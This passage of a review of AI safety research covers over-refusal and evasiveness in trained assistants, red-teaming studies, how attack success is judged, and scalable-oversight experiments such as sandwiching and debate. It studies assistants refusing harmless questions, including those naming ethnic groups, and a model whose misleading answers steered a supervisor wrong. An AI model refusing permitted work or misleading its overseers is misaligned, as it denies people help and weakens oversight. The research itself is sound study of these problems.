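The most common categories in the reviewed sample were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying or cheating, and bullying. Attempts to elicit non-violent unethical behaviour succeeded at the highest rate, perhaps because it is subtler. The researchers also did not know whether workers who asked about weapons or illegal drugs had the expertise to tell a dangerous answer from a useless one, so they suggested bringing in specialist organisations.

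### Protecting the workers and releasing the data

Red teaming exposes people to disturbing text, so the team interviewed professionals who work on content moderators' safety. The team gave attackers specific warnings, let them choose topics they could tolerate, and encouraged them to take breaks. The reviewers, who read other people's attacks, got more protection. They could preview a conversation and skip it, they shared a chat channel with the researchers, and they earned at least $20 an hour regardless of how much they finished. In an optional survey, 15 reviewers gave 49 responses, with an average rating for feeling upset of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4. The sample was small, and people who disliked the work may have been less likely to stay and answer.

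Anthropic then had to decide whether to publish the attacks. Other researchers could use them to build filters for harmful text, study what successful attacks have in common and develop automated red teaming. Few could afford to collect such data, because the crowdworkers alone had cost at least $60,000, and engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold. But the data could also help someone train a deliberately harmful model, and in June 2022 an independent researcher had already trained one on offensive posts from the forum 4chan. Publishing could also expose weaknesses in systems already in use, and the paper lists bad publicity for Anthropic as another drawback.

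Anthropic released the data after filtering out possible personal information, but kept its harmfulness classifier private. Ganguli and colleagues regretted making the decision largely alone and called for a neutral forum where developers could settle such questions together.

### What later researchers found in the data

Anthropic published the April paper's comparisons as the Helpful and Harmless dataset. By 2024, more than 1,000 papers had cited the work and developers had trained over 200 models on the data. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues read a random tenth of the 42,000 harmlessness conversations and classified the preferred answers. Only 11.8% were acceptable, with the assistant declining or explaining the problem. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or writing nonsense, and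 43.7% were harmful but less so than the alternative.

A preference model can still learn from a harmful answer when it is compared with a better one. The audit does confirm that the data contained few good replies to harmful requests, as Bai and colleagues had suspected. However, each conversation had only one annotator, and the annotators were the paper's own authors.

Chehbouni and colleagues also trained three small models on the data and tested them on safe questions that resemble harmful ones. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, refused 0.1% of the safe questions after training on helpfulness data alone and 33.7% after training on the full dataset. Its refusal rate on unsafe questions rose from 0.1% to 61.2%. In a test of safe questions about different groups, it refused 92% of those that mentioned African Americans and 20% of those that mentioned older people. The harmlessness conversations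 mention some groups, such as Muslims and Jews, much more often than the helpfulness conversations do, so a model can learn to associate a group's name with danger. Removing every conversation whose prompt named a group lowered GPT-2's refusal rate to 23.2% on safe questions, but also to 49.2% on unsafe ones. One of the other two models did not improve on safe questions.

These results probably overstate the problem in Anthropic's own assistants. Unlike Anthropic's method, the training began by imitating the preferred answers, including the harmful and broken ones. The test also counted any reply with a phrase like "I'm sorry" as a refusal, even if the model was only confused.

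Chehbouni and colleagues also surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite the April work. Half mention a trade-off or an alignment tax, generally as a consequence of making models safe rather than a possible result of poor data or crude objectives. Some conflict is unavoidable, since no answer to a request for help with a murder can be both fully obedient and harmless. But better data could prevent other failures, such as refusing a safe question because it names an ethnic group.

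### Measuring the success of an attack

It has remained unclear since the August study what counts as a successful attack. Researchers now usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge considers successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two such rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them accurately. Comparing the success rate of single attempts with that of the best of many attempts would break the first condition, just as it would to compare one medical treatment's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate.

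By these standards, the design of the August comparison between models is fairly sound, because workers had the same instructions and were assigned models at random. The comparison is weaker on accuracy, because one of its measures was a score that two of the four model types had been built to raise, and the human raters often disagreed.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, show how much red-teaming results depend on the judge. Of 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harmfulness and only five developed their own. They then applied eight automated judges to the same answers from two versions of Meta's Llama model. A human annotator found that one type of attack had succeeded on 4.2% of Llama 2's answers and 5.0% of Llama 3's, which is no real difference. One judge's figures were 4.4% and 1.9%, which made Llama 3 look safer,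 though that gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Another's were 3.5% and 7.7%, which made Llama 3 look more vulnerable. Large differences depended less on the judge, and a second type of attack scored far higher than the first with all eight.

### From refusals to safe answers

Some of these judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack. Chouldechova and colleagues note that researchers increasingly question this equation of refusal with safety, and developers have begun to train models differently. At OpenAI, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, observed that a model trained to refuse relies too much on how a request sounds. Their earlier model o3 answered a neutrally worded question about pyrotechnics in full, but refused a more suspicious-sounding request for the same information.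 Their new method, used in GPT-5, judges the answer instead of the request. It gives each answer a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and rewards the product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

Suppose a full answer to a risky question is very helpful but unsafe (*h* = 1, *s* = 0.1), a bare refusal is safe but nearly useless (*h* = 0.1, *s* = 1), and a general overview without dangerous details is safe and fairly helpful (*h* = 0.6, *s* = 1). The first two score 0.1 each, and the overview scores 0.6. Helpfulness includes explaining a refusal and suggesting alternatives, so some answers are better than others even when the model must decline a request. The 2022 harmlessness data lacked this incentive.

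Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT. The new method made answers safer when a request could serve either good or bad purposes, left safety about the same on openly malicious requests, and made the safe answers more helpful.

The wording of refusals in the training data also matters. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split each refusal into a stock apology and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on both parts answered 39% of harmless but alarming-sounding questions in one test, compared with 71% when trained on the explanations alone. Dropping the apologies left its compliance with harmful requests at 2% on one test but raised it from 2% to 6% on another. Explanations that named the specific problem worked better than generic ones,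 which supports the hope behind the "hostage negotiator". *ALTSTEER* (2026) is more conservative, keeping the refusal but adding explanations and constructive alternatives.

Anthropic responded to the problem of evasiveness in December 2022. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) concluded that their crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers, and that an assistant could get stuck giving them for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable question. They reused 42,496 prompts from the red-teaming work and had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers according to written principles. They trained the assistant on the rewritten answers, then had it produce pairs of new ones. A model chose the less harmful answer in each pair, which replaced human judgements of harm but not of helpfulness. The resulting assistant was "virtually never evasive", and crowdworkers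 found it less harmful than the earlier RLHF assistants at a given level of helpfulness. The comparison somewhat favoured the new assistant, because the workers were now told to prefer thoughtful answers to evasive ones when both were equally harmless, and the earlier kind of assistant had been trained on choices made without that instruction. With too much training, the new assistant could also become overly harsh or add stock reassurances to its replies to most red-team prompts.

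## November 2022: people supervising a model that knows more than they do

In an example from the April paper, the assistant traced the word "gaol" to "gaolium" and "gaolie", while a professional writer had given Medieval Latin "gabiola" and Old French "gayole". Errors like these are too subtle for raters to penalise, and they become a bigger problem as models come to know more than their raters. Scalable oversight is supervision that stays reliable when the model is more capable than its supervisors.

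Researchers in 2022 had no model that broadly exceeded human ability, so they could not directly study how people would supervise one. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) described a way to study this problem with existing models and tried a simple version on the April assistant.

### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy proposed the method, called sandwiching, in 2021. Researchers pick a task that a model can do better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people then try to get expert-quality work out of the model without help from experts. For example, people who cannot program might try to get code that a software engineer would accept.

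The experiment has three parties. The non-experts want a task done well but cannot do it or check it on their own. The model has most of the necessary knowledge but does not reliably use it. The experts only judge the result at the end. Bowman and colleagues call a model capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as showing it some solved examples, makes it perform well. A capable model that performs poorly when simply asked is, in their terms, misaligned on that task.

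In the inner loop, the non-experts keep adjusting how they use or train the model until they are convinced its work is reliable, and the experts then check whether it is. In the outer loop, researchers improve the method of supervision and run the inner loop again, until they know how often the method fails and how much harm the failures would do. The goal is a method that works on the first attempt without an expert check, because nobody could check a model that outperformed every expert.

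To simplify this, Bowman and colleagues kept the model fixed, so participants could talk to it but not retrain it, and used questions with known answers in place of experts. Using known answers made the experiment cheap but restricted the tasks to questions with one clear answer.

### The experiment

Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited two groups of five people. One group answered questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions at school, university and professional level. The other answered questions from QuALITY about stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. This group had five minutes per question, so they had to rely on the assistant to find the relevant passages.

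Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. The assistant was the 52-billion-parameter model from April, in the version trained only for helpfulness. Participants could ask it anything and could reset the conversation to clear its memory. They gave each answer with a confidence between 25% and 100%. The results count four of the five people in each group:

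| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone, average | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| People alone, weighted vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model, average | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The model got its best result by writing 20 chains of reasoning per question and using the answer from the one that a preference model scored highest. On MMLU, its prompt also included five solved examples.

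The weighted vote multiplies the probabilities that the four people gave to each answer *a*, and picks the answer with the highest product:

$$\text{score}(a) = \prod_{i=1}^{4} p_i(a)$$

The rule spreads a person's remaining probability evenly over the other three options and counts complete certainty as 99%, so one certain person can outvote three doubtful ones. For example, if three people choose A with 42% confidence and a fourth chooses B with 99%, B wins by about 29 to 1.

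Participants on MMLU learned to trust the assistant's facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Many asked for definitions before asking about the question, so that a wrong answer would not bias them. One participant, given a question about a deed that barred later owners from creating plots smaller than two acres, asked what each of the four legal terms in the options meant, then reset the conversation and asked which applied. Others turned each option into a separate true-or-false question and reset the conversation in between, to catch inconsistencies. On QuALITY, the most useful request was for a quotation, because participants could search the story for it.

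### How much the result supports

Working alone, the excluded participants scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY, far above the other participants and above the model's best results. Bowman and colleagues argue that such people violate the premise of sandwiching because they have little to gain from the model. Including them would raise the unaided averages to about 63% and 57%, still below the model's best. But excluding them makes it harder to see when assistance fails to help.

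Participants also saw the correct answer after each question. They learned little about the subject matter from this, since average accuracy rose by only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted questions, but they could see which strategies worked. People supervising a model on questions that nobody can answer would have to decide when a strategy was good enough to trust without this feedback.

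The samples were small. With 100 questions, a score of 75% has a standard error of about 4 points, so a lead of 10 points over the model is unlikely to be chance. The gain from assistance in the MMLU vote, from 66% to 78%, is less certain because the two votes used different questions, so the difference has a standard error of about 6 points. Four people per task are also too few to represent people in general.

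The assisted vote's confidence did little to identify its remaining mistakes. It reached maximum confidence on 84 of the MMLU questions, but only 81% of those answers were right, so about 16 of its 22 errors were made with maximum confidence. This may be partly because multiplying the four people's probabilities treats their opinions as independent, although all four had consulted the same assistant.

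Bowman and colleagues show how cross-examination can fail. The question was which style of leadership had produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by the psychologist Kurt Lewin and colleagues. A participant asked in separate conversations whether it was the laissez-faire style and whether it was the authoritarian one, and the assistant answered "false" both times. Its replies contradicted each other about which style had produced the least work, but both pointed away from the correct answer, which was authoritarian. The participant chose the democratic style.

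For these reasons, Bowman and colleagues did not conclude that chat would be enough to supervise more capable systems. They add that multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so the model had in effect trained for this kind of task, whereas oversight will matter most when models do something unfamiliar. A model may also have relevant knowledge that chatting with it does not bring out.

### Pooling knowledge or checking answers

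The MMLU result has a simpler explanation than skilled questioning. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. Suppose a person knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses among four options otherwise. An unaided score of 57.2% then gives

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4} = 0.572, \qquad k \approx 0.43$$

If this person accepts the model's direct answers to all the remaining questions, and those answers are right 57.2% of the time, the combined score is 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 76%. The participants scored 75.4%. The calculation is rough, because questions that people find hard are probably harder for the model too. For QuALITY, where participants could check the assistant's claims against the story, it gives 72%, a little below the observed 77%.

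In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues found some support for this explanation in the original data. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. On QuALITY, conversation length made no significant difference. People may have had longer conversations about harder questions, so the pattern does not prove that they were deferring. But it also does not suggest that extended questioning made them accurate.

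Pooling knowledge stops working once the model knows nearly everything its supervisors know. Recchia and colleagues therefore chose subjects unfamiliar to most people: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each of 192 participants answered four two-option questions, and the model's direct answer was right on exactly three. Participants received the strategies that had seemed to work in 2022. Their accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's direct answers.

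Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the rest. The arguments gave no significant overall benefit, but they helped on the questions the model got wrong.

In a second study, 106 freelancers each saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, again 75% right, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. They scored 74%, or 73% if GPT-4 had also suggested what to look up. Their research tended to make them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, and this still happened when later participants could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the effect to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Ten people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73%, and two of them beat all 106 others, but the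 group is too small to show that people do better without AI.

The balance of ability between people and AI probably explains much of the difference from 2022. Recchia and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. Together they usually did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. On MMLU in 2022, individuals and the model asked directly had identical scores, so each had something to contribute. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate AI agents in companies, cites the same meta-analysis and calls overreliance a central failure of human review.

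### Debate

An assistant working alone has no opponent to expose its errors. In debate, a method Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge decides between them. Debate should favour the truth if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, describe their test as a variant of sandwiching. They used people as the experts, mostly students from New York University's debate team. The judges never saw the QuALITY story, only the debaters' arguments and short verified quotations. The comparison was with "consultancy", in which a single expert argues for one of two answers and has the wrong one half the time. The judge's score was

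$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

where *p* is the final probability the judge gives to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. The logarithm rewards honest probabilities, and the second term discourages long debates. For a judge who already gives the correct answer 80%, another round pays off only if it raises that figure to about 83%.

Accuracy was 84% with debate, up from 74% with consultancy, and debate took about two-thirds as much text. In 52% of the mistakes under consultancy, the expert had obscured the relevant evidence. In 46% of the mistakes under debate, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. A more skilled debater might avoid such mistakes. With GPT-4 in place of the human experts, debate had no advantage over consultancy.

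Three months later, stronger AI debaters did produce an advantage. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote 16 versions of each argument and kept the one rated most persuasive:

| Experts and judges | No expert | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts, human judges (Michael and colleagues) | not listed | 74% | 84% |
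| AI experts, human judges (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI experts, AI judges (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, which also trains a single model to win people's approval.

Consultancy is a weak baseline, however, because a real assistant would not be wrong half the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), which used weaker language models as judges instead of people, also let the AI choose which answer to defend. Judges still accepted wrong answers less often in debate than in consultancy. They also did better with debate than when answering alone if the debaters had a text the judge could not see, but results on other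 tasks were mixed. Much of debate's benefit in the QuALITY experiments may therefore have come from showing judges passages of a hidden story, which would not help a supervisor who can see all the evidence but cannot follow the reasoning.

Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published test in which human judges did better with any such method than with a modern frontier model that simply argued for its own preferred answer. People usually use AI in a similar way. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a judge in consultancy.

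Judges may also start with firm opinions, which they rarely have about an unfamiliar science-fiction story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate still beat consultancy on disputed factual claims for every type of judge. Human judges were right about 70% of the time, and AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds did better.

In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues studied weak-to-strong training, in which a stronger model trains on labels produced by a weaker one. They measured whether the stronger model outperformed its supervisor. Their experiments included the training that Bowman and colleagues left out, but used a weak model in place of human supervisors. This method can therefore show whether a strong model does more than copy its supervisor's mistakes, but not which mistakes people would make.

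### Finding tasks that are still hard enough

Sandwiching needs a gap between the model and the experts, and that gap has largely closed on the tasks used in 2022. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, above the assisted vote's 78% and close to the estimated 90% for experts. Khan and colleagues found that a language model that could read the whole story answered 92.5% of hard QuALITY questions correctly when given two options. People with unlimited time had scored 89% on hard questions in the original four-option format. Researchers can still use both sets of questions if they choose an old model or hide the text from the judge, but the questions no longer provide a natural case in which experts can check a frontier model.

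Judging research may offer one. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher prefers. On 92 pairs, they estimate that other researchers would agree with the reference choice 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and nearly all the others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so their ranking means little.

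The reference choices came from ten researchers with six months to four years of experience, who scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, researchers agreed on 53% of choices, barely better than chance. Agreement reached 68% for choices that a researcher had discussed and felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale.

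The 77% figure therefore applies to clear cases, and it is approximate. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so the team combined scores from different people. Agreement was 83% where one person had scored both, but that was true of only 50 of the 92 pairs.

Some of the models' errors came from giving too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although the instructions told them not to. Hiding that question improved accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% when it used more computation. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough time to form a considered opinion, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 could not search the web.

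*TASTE* is not a full sandwiching experiment, because it includes no non-experts trying to get better judgements from a model. It also lacks the known answers that made the 2022 experiment easy to score. A proposal that experts prefer may still lead to poor research, and a model that disagreed with them for good reasons would lose points.
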